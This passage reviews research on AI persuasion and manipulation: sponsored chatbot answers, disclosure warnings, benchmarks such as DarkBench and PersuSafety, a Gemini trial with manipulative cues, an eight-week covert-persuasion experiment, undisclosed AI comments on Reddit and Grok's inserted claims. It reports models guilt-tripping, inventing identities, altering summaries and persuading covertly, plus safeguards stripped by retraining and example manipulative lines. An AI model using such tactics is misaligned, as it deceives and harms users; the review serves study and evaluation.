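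Longer lessons may also help. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) describes a roughly 15-minute exercise in which people play the part of a model in training. The exercise made them less likely to be persuaded by AI in realistic scenarios. Their self-rated knowledge of AI also rose, but that did not explain the effect, so a quiz on how chatbots work may be a poor measure of whether someone can resist a chatbot's persuasion.

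General warnings have the advantage of not depending on the honesty of whoever runs the chatbot. But they leave residents to protect themselves, which is the shift in responsibility that worries Klenk.

### Sponsored answers

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested whether the labels advertising has long used to identify paid content still work when a chatbot does the selling. In the study, 2,012 American e-book readers chose a book they expected to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 titles. Five leading models served as the shop assistant. The software randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time.

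| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books listed first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books listed first with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

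(The last column averages the share of books that each person correctly named as promoted. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.)

Moving from a search engine to a chatbot made little difference to how many participants chose a sponsored book until the researchers told the chatbot to persuade. When they added the warning and labels to the persuasive chatbot, the share choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. This is weaker evidence than the British equivalence test, because the standard errors allow for anything from a drop of about 12 points to a rise of 1. The labelled version also ran about three weeks after the unlabelled one, as part of a second study. Even a drop of 12 points would have left about half of the participants choosing a sponsored book.

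The models' sales methods help explain why the labels had so little effect. The models described sponsored books at length and with enthusiasm, but added caveats to the other books or described them flatly. The more a model talked down the other books in a conversation, the more likely the reader was to choose a sponsored one. Readers can't tell from a label on one book that the dull description of the next is part of the same sales pitch. Some models also presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality.

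Choosing a book that costs less than $10 is a minor decision, and people may be more careful when choosing a loan or a laptop. On the other hand, the researchers assigned sponsors at random. A real advertiser could promote a book to the readers most likely to want it, and might do better.

According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns on ChatGPT by October 2026, about eight months after the company introduced ads. The ads were available in 89 countries, and more than 1.2 billion people used ChatGPT each week. Osmundson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that the ad system uses a custom LLM to work out what a user wants over several turns and runs auctions for sponsored placements.

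*LLMAdBench* (2026), a test based on people's preferences, compares different positions for the same ad in the same AI-generated answer, with and without a label. An ad at the start is easy to notice but delays the answer.

A clearly separate ad resembles the book experiment's neutral placement, which hardly affected what people chose. A newer format is closer to the persuading shop assistant. In September 2026, *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents* (Schwartz, 2026) reported that OpenAI was testing ads that open a conversation with a business-sponsored agent. Users can see from the name who is paying, but they would also need to know whether the business has told the agent to talk down its competitors.

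### Whether disclosure amounts to consent

An operator might argue that anyone who has read an honest notice and keeps chatting has agreed to be persuaded. This argument has some merit, because influence that the resident knows about is not manipulation under Susser and colleagues' test, and Breakey allows someone who openly argues for one side to leave the other side's case to others.

In the British experiment, people who had read the chatbot's instructions were persuaded less, but their views still moved by 6.3 points. This remaining effect does not by itself count against the argument, because good reasons should still change some minds after people learn who is offering them. A disclosure that reduced every effect to zero would also block rational persuasion.

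A better objection is that people may see a notice without taking it in. About a fifth of the intent group did not correctly recall the disclosure a few minutes later. In the book experiment, participants could swap their book for $1, and Salvi and colleagues offered the swap again after explaining the study in full. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points both among people who had seen no labels and among people who had seen labels and a warning all along, so the second group apparently hadn't learned from the labels what they would have wanted to know.

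A resident who agrees to hear an advocate hasn't agreed to invented figures or guilt trips. She also can't tell from a general notice which sentences the system tailored to her. *Sensed but Not Told* raises this problem for systems that adapt to a person's bodily signals, where a disclosure may reveal that sensing takes place but not when or how it changed a reply.

A resident also needs a real chance to refuse the persuasion. If the chatbot is the only quick way to find out about exemptions, one who dislikes the notice has to put up with the persuasion or go without the information. The council could fix this by putting the same facts on an ordinary web page.

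Even a resident who understands the notice and is free to leave depends on the honesty of whoever wrote it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that an operator's statement of purpose can mislead, and argue that such statements should be binding and open to audit. An accurate notice can also mislead. Suppose the council publishes its whole system prompt, which asks for a fair and friendly case for the charge, but uses a reward model to pick the replies most likely to persuade each resident. The notice would be accurate, but residents would not know how the system chose the replies they read. An auditor would need to see the training and selection methods as well as the prompt.

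### The cost to honest messages

Disclosure can also weaken messages that people would be better off believing. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT talk with 2,144 Americans who held a mistaken belief about economics, such as the belief that every job an immigrant takes is one fewer for a citizen. They told the model to argue truthfully for the consensus among economists. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the political party they opposed. Others also read about the political ties of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

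Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 after the shorter warning and by 0.86 after the longer one, so the longer warning made the drop 28% smaller. Among people who had held the belief strongly, the share who completely reversed their view fell from 34% to 22%. Participants who got the longer warning wrote and argued more, and afterwards they trusted AI chatbots less.

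The longer warning was slanted. An earlier version of the paper, *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, gives its wording. Republicans read about Altman's donations to Democrats, while Democrats read about his $1 million donation to Trump's inaugural fund. Both statements were true, but each group saw only the one likely to put them off. A rival campaign could use such "disclosures" to discredit a truthful chatbot.

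A fourth group read that AI systems may still be biased despite their designers' efforts, and this made no clear difference. Orchinik and Rand's warning was just as general but mentioned manipulation. The contrast again suggests that people react more to a suspected motive than to a possible flaw.

*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* reports that readers doubted headlines with that label even when they were true, because they assumed an AI had written the whole article without human help.

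The British experiment gives some support to this objection. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used the automatic method of Hackenburg and colleagues to check their chatbot's 12,681 claims, and classified 95.7% as accurate. (GPT-4o scored 62% under the same prompt in 2025.) The intent disclosure therefore halved the effect of mostly accurate information. But the chatbot presented only one side of each policy, and it is sensible for readers to discount a case they know is one-sided. The lost effect is more worrying in the economics experiment, where the model was correcting a mistake.

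If disclosure weakens a stop-smoking service's messages, fewer people could quit. Even so, Breakey's objection to well-meant omissions applies to a service that withholds disclosure to keep its messages persuasive. Disclosure may also weaken the messages only slightly when the reader shares the goal. A notice that the chatbot will encourage quitting would not alarm a smoker who has asked for help, so persuasion-knowledge theory predicts little resistance. None of these experiments tested that case.

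These experiments also don't show whether warnings make people better judges or just harder to persuade. Researchers could find out by giving the same warning before conversations that argue for true claims and for false ones. A warning that improved people's judgement would reduce belief in the false claims much more than in the true ones.

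## Tests of whether models manipulate

A warning helps only people who see and understand it. Developers can also test a model for manipulation before releasing it. They can measure its propensity, meaning how often it uses manipulative methods, or its efficacy, meaning how often it changes people's minds or behaviour. A chatbot that keeps trying to make drivers feel guilty has a high propensity even if every driver ignores it.

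Researchers use three main kinds of test. In the cheapest, they put a fixed list of questions to the model and have a second model, called a judge, score the answers. In the second, another model plays the user, so researchers can run thousands of whole conversations, including on subjects too dangerous to try on people. The third is a trial with human participants. Only a trial can measure whether people change their minds, but it is slow and expensive, and researchers can't ethically let a model do participants real harm.

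### Fixed questions

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested models for "dark patterns", a term from web design for features that steer users against their own intentions. It used 660 prompts in six categories: favouring the developer's products, faking friendship to keep users coming back, agreeing with users to flatter them, posing as a person, producing harmful content, and "sneaking", which means changing the meaning of a text when asked to summarise or rephrase it. Each of 14 models answered every prompt once, and three judge models checked each answer for the relevant pattern.

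On average, 48% of the answers showed the pattern. The rate ranged from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. Sneaking was the most common pattern, at 79%, and flattering agreement was the least common, at 13%. A model's average can conceal large differences between patterns. Claude 3.5 Sonnet posed as a person in only 1% of the relevant answers but used sneaking in 84%.

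Every model gets the same prompts, so a test like this is good for comparing models or checking an update. But Kran and colleagues wrote the prompts to provoke bad behaviour, so the 48% is not an estimate of how often ordinary users encounter it. The test also scores single answers, so it misses pressure that builds up over a conversation. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier. The prompts are public, and Kran and colleagues suggest training models on them, which could improve a model's score without improving its behaviour elsewhere.

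### Simulated users

*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) describes the Attempt to Persuade Evaluation, which measures whether a model will try to persuade at all. The evaluation instructs the model to convince a user of one of 600 statements, ranging from harmless opinions to conspiracy theories and incitement to violence. GPT-4o plays the user, who starts with a belief in the statement of 20 out of 100 or less. In each of three rounds, a judge model classifies the tested model's latest message as a persuasion attempt or not, and separate software detects refusals. The score doesn't depend on whether the simulated user is persuaded, so it doesn't matter how well a model imitates a person changing their mind.

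Every model tried to persuade on harmless topics. On 100 clearly harmful ones, such as human trafficking and torture, GPT-4o tried to persuade on 59 (64 in another run in the same paper), although it refused every direct request for help with the same acts. Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried in about 30% of cases, while OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4 Sonnet almost always refused. After Kowal and colleagues used OpenAI's own customisation service to retrain GPT-4o and remove its safeguards, it refused almost nothing.

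*LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents PersuSafety, a test that also examines how a model behaves once it has agreed to persuade. The test has 472 unethical tasks, such as financial scams, and 100 ethically neutral ones. The model talks with a simulated target for up to 15 turns. People check whether the model refused, and if it didn't, a judge model scores its use of 15 unethical tactics from 0 (absent) to 2 (clearly present).

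Of the eight models tested, all from 2024 or earlier, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused unethical tasks most often but used unethical tactics heavily in those it accepted. Liu and colleagues conclude that safety training can teach a model to refuse without teaching it to behave well after it agrees. That may be right, but each model's score covers only the tasks it accepted, so Claude's comes from a smaller and perhaps unusual set. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also the judge.

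The result on neutral tasks matters more for ordinary operators. When the researchers told Claude about the target's emotional weaknesses, its score for guilt-tripping rose from 0.70 to 1.28, although the goal was harmless and nobody had asked for guilt trips. If the council gave its chatbot notes on which residents are anxious, the chatbot might also use more guilt-tripping, even if the council didn't intend it.

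Newer models refuse more manipulation tasks, which makes their scores harder to interpret. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (October 2026), Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie ran nine automated tests on 15 models. Claude Fable 5.1 came in the top two on four of the five tests of rational persuasion, but in the bottom two on all three reliable tests of manipulation. Fable refused every round of one of those three, a game in which the model must get its partner to say a secret word without noticing.

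When told to write a paragraph supporting a false claim, GPT-5.6 Sol rarely refused outright, but in 64% of cases it corrected the claim instead. When it did argue for the claim, it convinced the simulated reader 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model. A low score on such a test may therefore mean either that a model can't manipulate or that it won't. A model that can but won't could still become manipulative if someone removes its safeguards, as Kowal and colleagues did with GPT-4o.

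(Dementaviciute and colleagues included a version of PersuSafety, but it used only neutral requests and scored how effective the attempts were. It doesn't show whether newer models have stopped using unethical tactics.)

### Google DeepMind's trial of Gemini 3 Pro

Google DeepMind tested its model on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Akbulut and colleagues report nine experiments, one on each of three subjects in each country. In the public policy experiments, participants rated their support for a measure such as live facial recognition by the police. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between two supplements, one stronger and the other with fewer side effects.

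About a third of the participants then read six information cards. The rest chatted with Gemini for at least five rounds, without knowing that it had been given an aim, such as winning support for the policy. For half of them, Gemini was given only the aim and instructed not to invent information or deceive anyone. For the other half, it was also instructed to use specific manipulative cues. The cards were one-sided too, so the comparison measures how much more effect a chat has than reading a one-sided case.

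The team chose eight cues with the help of outside experts. The examples below are invented for a congestion-charge chatbot.

| Cue | Example |
|---|---|
| Appeal to guilt | "Children are ill because of trips like yours." |
| Appeal to fear | "Without the charge, nobody will be able to breathe here in five years." |
| Othering and maligning | "Only selfish people oppose this." |
| Doubt in one's environment | "You can't believe anything the local paper prints." |
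| Doubt in one's own perception | "You're misremembering how bad the traffic was." |
| False promise | "Support the charge and your rent will fall." |
| Social conformity pressure | "Everyone on your street has signed. Why haven't you?" |
| False urgency or scarcity | "If you don't decide tonight, you lose your say." |

A judge model checked only the policy conversations for these cues. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when Gemini was instructed to use them, and in 8.8% when it was given only the aim. Appeals to fear, maligning and appeals to guilt were the most common. Giving a model a goal can therefore lead to some manipulation even when the operator has forbidden deception.

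The team measured actions as well as beliefs. The percentages below come from the study's participant counts, and the rows on switching include only people who started on the other side.

| Outcome | Cards | Gemini, aim only | Gemini, told to use cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: signed a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: gave up part of a bonus as a donation | 12% | 15% | 15% |
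| Finance: switched preferred fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: staked a bonus on their chosen investments | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Finance: asked to see an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Health: switched preferred supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: gave up part of a bonus for a trial pack | 10% | 10% | 11% |
| Health: asked to see an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |

Gemini had its largest effects in finance. In policy, it changed more minds and got more signatures than the cards did, but the increase in donations could be due to chance. In health, it made no clear difference to what people did. Among people who already leaned towards the supplement it was promoting, the aim-only version did worse than the cards, with half of those given that version moving at least halfway to the end of the scale, compared with 58% of those who read the cards.

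The cards may explain part of the difference between health and finance. The health cards looked like reviews from other users and worked well, while the finance cards moved only 17% of people who already leaned their way, so an equally persuasive chatbot would look much more effective in finance. Participants also found Gemini more repetitive and less knowledgeable about health, and the team suggests that its safeguards may have made it stick rigidly to its instructions.

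More frequent cues did not consistently bring more success. In the policy conversations, the cue rate more than tripled when Gemini was instructed to use cues, but the instruction made no clear difference to any of the four outcomes measured. Across the three subjects, it clearly helped on three of 12 outcomes. In the policy conversations, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with smaller changes in belief and behaviour, while maligning opponents and casting doubt on other sources were associated with larger changes in belief. These are only correlations, and Gemini may have turned to fear or guilt when someone was already resisting.

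A developer therefore can't infer efficacy from propensity. The efficacy figures don't isolate manipulation either, because good reasons also change minds, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy". The 46% who switched sides on a policy after talking to the aim-only version include people who heard a better argument. If manipulation causes process harm even when it fails, the cue rate is worth measuring whether or not it predicts anything.

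The funds, the supplements and the organisations behind the petitions were invented, and participants had to keep the study's browser window open so that they couldn't look them up. They believed they were risking part of a bonus of about £3, and learned the truth afterwards from a video and a compulsory quiz. Using invented stakes protected participants, but it also kept them from checking what they were told, which is a normal defence against manipulation. People deciding about a real medicine may already know something about it and can ask a pharmacist. On the other hand, someone who is frightened or in debt may be easier to manipulate than a paid participant with so little at stake.

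### Differences between countries

Participants in India differed clearly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while more than half of the comparisons between the UK and the US showed no clear difference. In policy and health, Indian participants were more likely to commit to an action or give up money, but less likely to strengthen their existing views.

The differences between countries partly reflect how readily each group signs petitions or gives up a bonus in any study, because the team pooled people who had read cards with people who had talked to Gemini. They therefore don't establish that Gemini manipulates Indians more easily. The topics also differed. Indian participants considered farm subsidies and Indian funds, while Americans considered public broadcasting and Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. The results do show that a developer who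 tests only in Britain and the US can't assume the same figures for India. To compare susceptibility, researchers would need to measure how much more effect Gemini has than the cards in each country separately, ideally on the same topic.

### Persuasion that nobody asked for

In all these tests, the researchers gave the model something to argue for or wrote prompts to provoke it. In *Spontaneous Persuasion* (April 2026), Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra examined what models do when people simply want information or advice. They took 40 popular Reddit questions on marketing, politics, mental health and general knowledge. A model played users with 15 styles of reply, such as arguing, venting or asking for facts. Five models answered, both with and without an instruction to be persuasive, producing 6,000 conversations.

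A judge model checked a sample of the replies for 40 persuasive techniques. Of 7,657 replies written without any instruction to persuade, 7,654 contained at least one. Appeals to logic appeared in 69%, and framing (presenting a matter in a particular light) in 34%. In conversations about mental health, the models offered more emotional support, and 53% of replies contained encouragement, compared with 20% overall.

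That sounds alarming mainly because the researchers count so much as persuasion. A good answer to "why is the sky blue?" counts as an appeal to logic, and telling a depressed student that help exists counts as encouragement. Poungpeth and colleagues caution that a message can contain a technique without being persuasive. Google DeepMind used a much narrower list, and its results are far less alarming. When the team told Gemini only to help a simulated user reach a decision about a policy, the judge found a manipulative cue in 1.9% of replies.

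The audit also checked 372 popular Reddit comments on the same questions and found at least one technique in 63% of them. People used fewer logical appeals than the models did, and more negative emotion and personal experience. Chatbots tend to write longer replies, which leaves more room for at least one technique, so the gap between them and people doesn't mean that chatbots try harder to persuade.

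The most useful result is that when the models were told to persuade, the share of replies that encouraged the user to reflect fell from about 21% to under 4%, while framing rose by 18 percentage points. Users can hardly notice that a chatbot has stopped encouraging them to reflect, and a test that checks only for threats and guilt trips would miss it too.

### How far to trust the judge models

Researchers check a judge model by comparing its verdicts with people's. In the Attempt to Persuade Evaluation, the judge agreed with the majority of three human raters 84% of the time, and 77% on clearly harmful topics. With each of four other models as the judge, GPT-4o's rate of persuasion attempts on those topics ranged from 56% to 65%, so the finding that it usually tried to persuade doesn't depend on one judge. But when Kowal and colleagues asked judges to rate the strength of an attempt on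 a 100-point scale, the judges' accuracy was close to chance.

For PersuSafety, human reviewers found 92.6% of the judge model's verdicts correct. This is probably a less strict check than having people score the conversations without seeing the verdicts. Judge models may also favour models from their own family. In DarkBench, the Gemini judge found less favouritism towards Google's products in Gemini's answers than the Claude and GPT judges did.

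Google DeepMind's judge was 94.8% accurate against experts' labels on clear cases. On a harder set of replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, its accuracy against ordinary raters fell to 57.3%. Experts who reviewed some of these replies agreed with the judge only slightly more than expected by chance, and with the ordinary raters even less. If people can't agree on whether a sentence is a guilt trip or a fair reminder, there is no firm standard for measuring the judge's accuracy.

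A judge's errors distort the reported rate most when manipulation is rare. Suppose a judge catches 94% of real cues but also wrongly flags 5% of clean replies (the 5% is invented). If 43 replies in 1,000 really contain a cue, it will flag about 40 of those and about 48 clean ones, giving a reported rate of 8.8%, about twice the true rate. With the same judge, a reported rate of 30.3% would mean a true rate of about 28%. This is why the gap between Gemini's two versions is more trustworthy than the 8.8% figure.

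Simulated users are another source of error. When Google DeepMind repeated its policy test with a model playing the participant, the cue rate rose from 30.3% to 64.5% with the instruction to use cues, and from 8.8% to 22.3% without it. The team thinks the simulated participants behaved differently from real ones, which seems likely, since their instructions fixed how expert and how resistant they should be. The researchers could also prompt Gemini more aggressively when no person would read the result. In both versions of the test, the instruction roughly tripled the cue rate. Simulations may therefore be good enough to compare two sets of instructions, but they can badly overstate how often real users would encounter manipulation.

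### Whether one test can stand in for another

A single test is unlikely to show a developer how manipulative a model is in general. In their comparison of nine tests, Dementaviciute and colleagues ranked the 15 models on each test and calculated how far the rankings agreed, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The average for the eight reliable tests was 0.25. Most tests put the smallest models near the bottom, but the average agreement was zero among the five most advanced models, which worry regulators most.

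Leaving out refusals raised the average only to 0.34, and random error was too small to explain the remaining disagreement. The tests seem to measure different abilities. The five tests of rational persuasion agreed moderately with each other, at 0.56, largely because more capable models did better on most of them. The three tests of manipulation hardly agreed. That pattern is tentative because there were so few tests, but it fits a result that Dementaviciute and colleagues summarise from Zaman and colleagues (2026), who put six models through six situations that gave them a chance to manipulate. A model's rank in one situation barely predicted its rank in another.

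Dementaviciute and colleagues recommend running several tests that match the risk, and reporting refusals, including indirect ones, separately from success. That would help a company decide whether a model is safe enough to release. The council needs a more specific test, because its system prompt, subject and residents differ from those in the published tests. It could use a judge model to search the chatbot's real conversations for the eight cues, and ask people to check a random sample of the replies, including some that the judge model did not flag.

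## Persuasion in ordinary use: a field experiment and reported cases

The council's logs would also show how often residents mention the congestion charge at all. In most experiments so far, researchers chose the subject and paid people to discuss it. People who use an assistant for recipes and spreadsheets may never raise that subject, so an operator who hopes to persuade them has to find a way to bring it up.

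### Eight weeks with a hidden instruction

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested what happens when an operator does this secretly. They built a chatbot service with web search, a voice mode and a choice of two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. They emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 people enrolled. Participants who already used another assistant could import a summary of their preferences from it.

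For the first four weeks, the researchers paid people to use the service for tasks such as planning a trip, so that they would get to know and trust it. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups.

- The covert group (1,422 people) got a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone with no conditions.
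- The control group (1,106 people) kept the ordinary chatbot.
- The open group (632 people) also kept the ordinary chatbot, but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income as part of the final survey.

The model's hidden instruction was to wait until a conversation touched on jobs, money, taxes or a similar subject, and then add "one or two sentences" making its case, at most once per conversation. For the next eight weeks, the researchers paid every participant $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, on any subject.

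The researchers chose basic income because people should be easy to persuade about it. Few Americans have firm views on it, and many everyday questions about work and money lead to it. AI companies also have an interest in the policy as a response to job losses, so one of them might plausibly try to steer its users' views on it.

| Measure | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One openly persuasive conversation |
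|---|---|---|
| Shift in the intended direction (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in the share supporting $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |

The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero. It counts as statistically significant because the researchers planned to test only for movement in the intended direction, which is an easier test to pass. The estimated one-point shift in support could be anywhere between a loss of 1.6 points and a gain of 3.7, and none of the seven interim weekly surveys showed a clear effect.

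The open conversation had about ten times the covert effect, but the researchers measured it as soon as the conversation ended, whereas someone in the covert group might have last read about basic income weeks before the survey. In the first of the large British experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o kept roughly 40% of its effect after a month. If the open conversation faded at the same rate, its effect would fall from 0.36 to about 0.14, which is four times the covert effect.

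### People assigned to the covert chatbot and people it reached

The 0.034 figure is an intention-to-treat estimate, which means it averages over everyone assigned to the covert chatbot, including people to whom it never mentioned basic income. It is the right figure for judging what a company could achieve across its users by changing an instruction to its chatbot, because the chatbot would also not raise the topic with many of them.

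Velez and colleagues also estimated the effect on the people who heard the argument. Simply comparing them with the control group would be unfair, since people who talk to a chatbot about money may differ from people who don't. The researchers instead started from the difference that random assignment had made. Assignment to the covert chatbot raised the share of people who had at least one conversation in which it argued its assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the instruction could change opinions only through such conversations, the whole average effect must come from those 51%, so the effect on them is 0.034 / 0.51, or about 0.07 standard deviations. (The calculation also assumes that the instruction made nobody *less* likely to hear the argument, which seems safe.)

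This second estimate shows how much of the gap comes from failing to reach people. If an argument as strong as the open conversation had reached 51% of the group, the average effect would have been about 0.18 (0.36 × 0.51). The actual average was less than a fifth of that. Limited reach therefore roughly halved the effect, and the rest of the gap must come from the argument's weak effect on people who heard it.

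The argument was weak partly because it was short. In a typical conversation that mentioned basic income, the sentences naming it totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Arguments against basic income often began by conceding its benefits. Hearing more of these asides didn't seem to change people's views more. The researchers used people's earlier conversations to predict who would give the chatbot the most chances to argue. The top third had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but their views changed no more.

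The effect probably also fades with time. Among people who had a conversation in which basic income could naturally come up in the 24 hours before the survey, covert persuasion had an effect of 0.10 standard deviations, about three times the overall figure. This is only weak evidence of fading, because these people were not a random sample and the researchers ran the analysis after seeing the results. Fading would matter in an election because an operator could concentrate its persuasion in the last few days before the vote.

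A side experiment earlier in the study supports the idea that covert persuasion can work when the subject is sure to come up. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. The chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue to half of them that social media is good for mental health, and it gave the other half a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinions 0.17 standard deviations further toward that view than the balanced version did. The difference was 0.10 after three weeks and had almost disappeared after nine.

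### Why 40% never encountered the subject

The researchers had expected the chatbot to mention basic income to nearly everyone in the covert group, but after five weeks it had done so with only a third. For all three groups, they then added an economics story to the service's daily news digest and suggested economic questions on its home page. By the end, the chatbot had mentioned basic income to 60% of the covert group.

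Part of the explanation is that people rarely talked about political subjects. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations, and everyday questions about money and work in another 4.5%. Other political subjects were rarer, with immigration coming up in 0.3% of conversations and abortion in 0.04%.

According to the researchers' software, participants each had about 18 conversations in which they wrote something that could have led to basic income, but the chatbot raised it in only 11% of these, or about two per person. The chatbot had instructions to mention the subject only where it fitted naturally, and a second model sometimes deleted a closing paragraph that seemed forced. A less cautious operator could have reached more people, at a greater risk of being discovered.

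### What users noticed

Even this restrained version made some people suspicious. On a five-point scale, the covert group's average agreement that the service was trying to persuade them was 0.13 points higher than the control group's, and their agreement that it felt biased was 0.12 points higher. They were also slightly less willing to recommend the service or keep using it. However, their trust in it and the number of messages they sent were not clearly lower.

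These averages include the 40% who never encountered the subject, so the people who did may have reacted about twice as strongly. Even then, they would have reacted much less strongly than people did to the open conversation, which was roughly ten times as noticeable as the covert persuasion on both questions.

Velez and colleagues argue that covert manipulation has a commercial cost because it drives users away. The evidence is fairly thin. The differences were barely statistically significant, and the researchers treat this part of the analysis as exploratory. The participants were paid, which gave them a reason to stay, so real customers might leave more readily. But a company that badly wanted to influence a law might accept slightly lower ratings.

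A vague suspicion of bias also gives a user little protection, because the user may not know which subject the assistant has been told to raise or which of its sentences to discount. Under Susser and colleagues' test, that influence is still hidden.

### How the result could be wrong in either direction

Parts of the experiment's design probably made persuasion easier than usual. The researchers chose an easy subject, paid people to keep talking, and added features that steered conversations towards economics. They expect smaller effects on a more divisive issue or in a prominent election.

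Other features of the study could have led them to underestimate what a determined company could do. They changed only the system prompt, whereas a company could train the model itself, as Hackenburg and colleagues did with their reward model. Four weeks is also a short time to build trust compared with the years people may spend with a commercial assistant. Participants knew they were in a study and that they might read persuasive material, which probably put some of them on guard.

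Fewer than one in a thousand people invited enrolled, and participants were more Democratic and more politically engaged than voters in general. This doesn't bias the comparison between the groups, but people who take little interest in politics might respond differently. The researchers also cancelled a second survey, planned for four weeks later, because the first effect was so small. The experiment therefore can't show whether the covert effect lasted.

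### Undisclosed AI comments on r/changemyview

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. They can publicly award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. Researchers at the University of Zurich used this system to test AI persuasion. They posted AI-written comments from ordinary-looking accounts without the knowledge or consent of anyone on the forum.

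*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), an article for the research organisation Forethought, reports that the accounts were better at changing minds than 98% of real users. In some comments, the accounts posed as invented people, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments. Its moderators made the experiment public in April 2025 and complained to the university. The researchers replied that telling people would have made the study impossible, that they had checked each comment for harm before posting it, and that the findings were important. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish.

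The forum's users had agreed to argue with other people under rules that excluded what the researchers did. This weakens the researchers' best argument, that these users had come to have their views challenged. Someone who tells a stranger about a painful experience because the stranger claims to have been through the same thing has not agreed to confide in software. The false identities also misled everyone else who read the comments, and the researchers could not identify all of those readers to correct them afterwards.

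The study also probably didn't need this much secrecy. The researchers could have recruited forum members who agreed to see some AI comments over several months without knowing which ones. Similarly, the consent form in the basic-income experiment mentioned persuasive material but didn't name the subject. Asking for consent would have put some forum members on guard and perhaps reduced the effect, but researchers accept some loss of realism in most studies with human participants.

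Linch calls the study unethical and thinks this makes its results more realistic, because people who use AI to manipulate others will lie too. The point about lying is fair, but the results are hard to interpret. A delta records that someone says their view changed, and the change may not last. Forum members differ from people who never asked for an argument, and other users' success rates depend on which posts they choose to answer. The reported figures don't show whether the invented identities made the comments persuasive or whether honest comments would have worked as well.

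Linch compares the result with an OpenAI test in which GPT-4o's arguments ranked at about the 78th percentile of comments from the same forum. Paid reviewers rated the arguments in that test, whereas on Reddit the posters awarded the deltas. The difference between the 78th and 98th percentiles may therefore be due as much to how persuasion was measured as to the lies in the Reddit experiment.

The case shows that a small team could pass off AI-written comments as human for months in a forum full of practised debaters. It is much weaker evidence of how persuasive AI is elsewhere.

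### Grok's claims about South Africa

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations. Users had asked about subjects such as baseball and sinus treatments, according to Velez and colleagues. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt and began publishing its prompts.

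Outsiders could see the replies because Grok posts many of them publicly on the social network X. But they had to rely on the company's account of the cause, and they couldn't check who made the change or why. There is also no good evidence about whether the replies changed anyone's mind, and they most likely confused people who had asked about baseball.

The episode shows that one edit to a prompt can alter what a chatbot tells a very large number of people within hours. People noticed this edit because it was absurd and the replies were public. If another company had slipped a sentence about basic income into private conversations, only where it fitted, people might not have noticed. We know only about the cases that were discovered, so we can't infer from them how many others there have been.

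### Campaign texts in the 2026 midterms

Political campaigns in the US used chatbots more openly in 2026, mostly by text message. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes how Ace Parsi, a Democratic congressional candidate in West Virginia, used AI to text voters, though he calls himself "personally pretty against AI". Campaigns load these chatbots with approved material and use them to record what each voter cares about. Some also use them to try to change voters' minds.

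NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) reports that a person almost always writes and sends the first message, and the AI takes over if the voter replies. A partner at Vector Political, a firm that sells the service, said that 5–10% of people respond and that 10–20% of those exchange ten or more texts, which works out to 0.5–2% of the people contacted. The firm had sent 2.5 million texts and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every hundred texts.

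These are a seller's own figures, and the real rates may be lower. Tadepalli cites a campaign in which only 1.7% of targeted voters replied. By either count, most people don't reply, so even a chatbot that can out-argue a champion debater usually gets no chance to persuade them.

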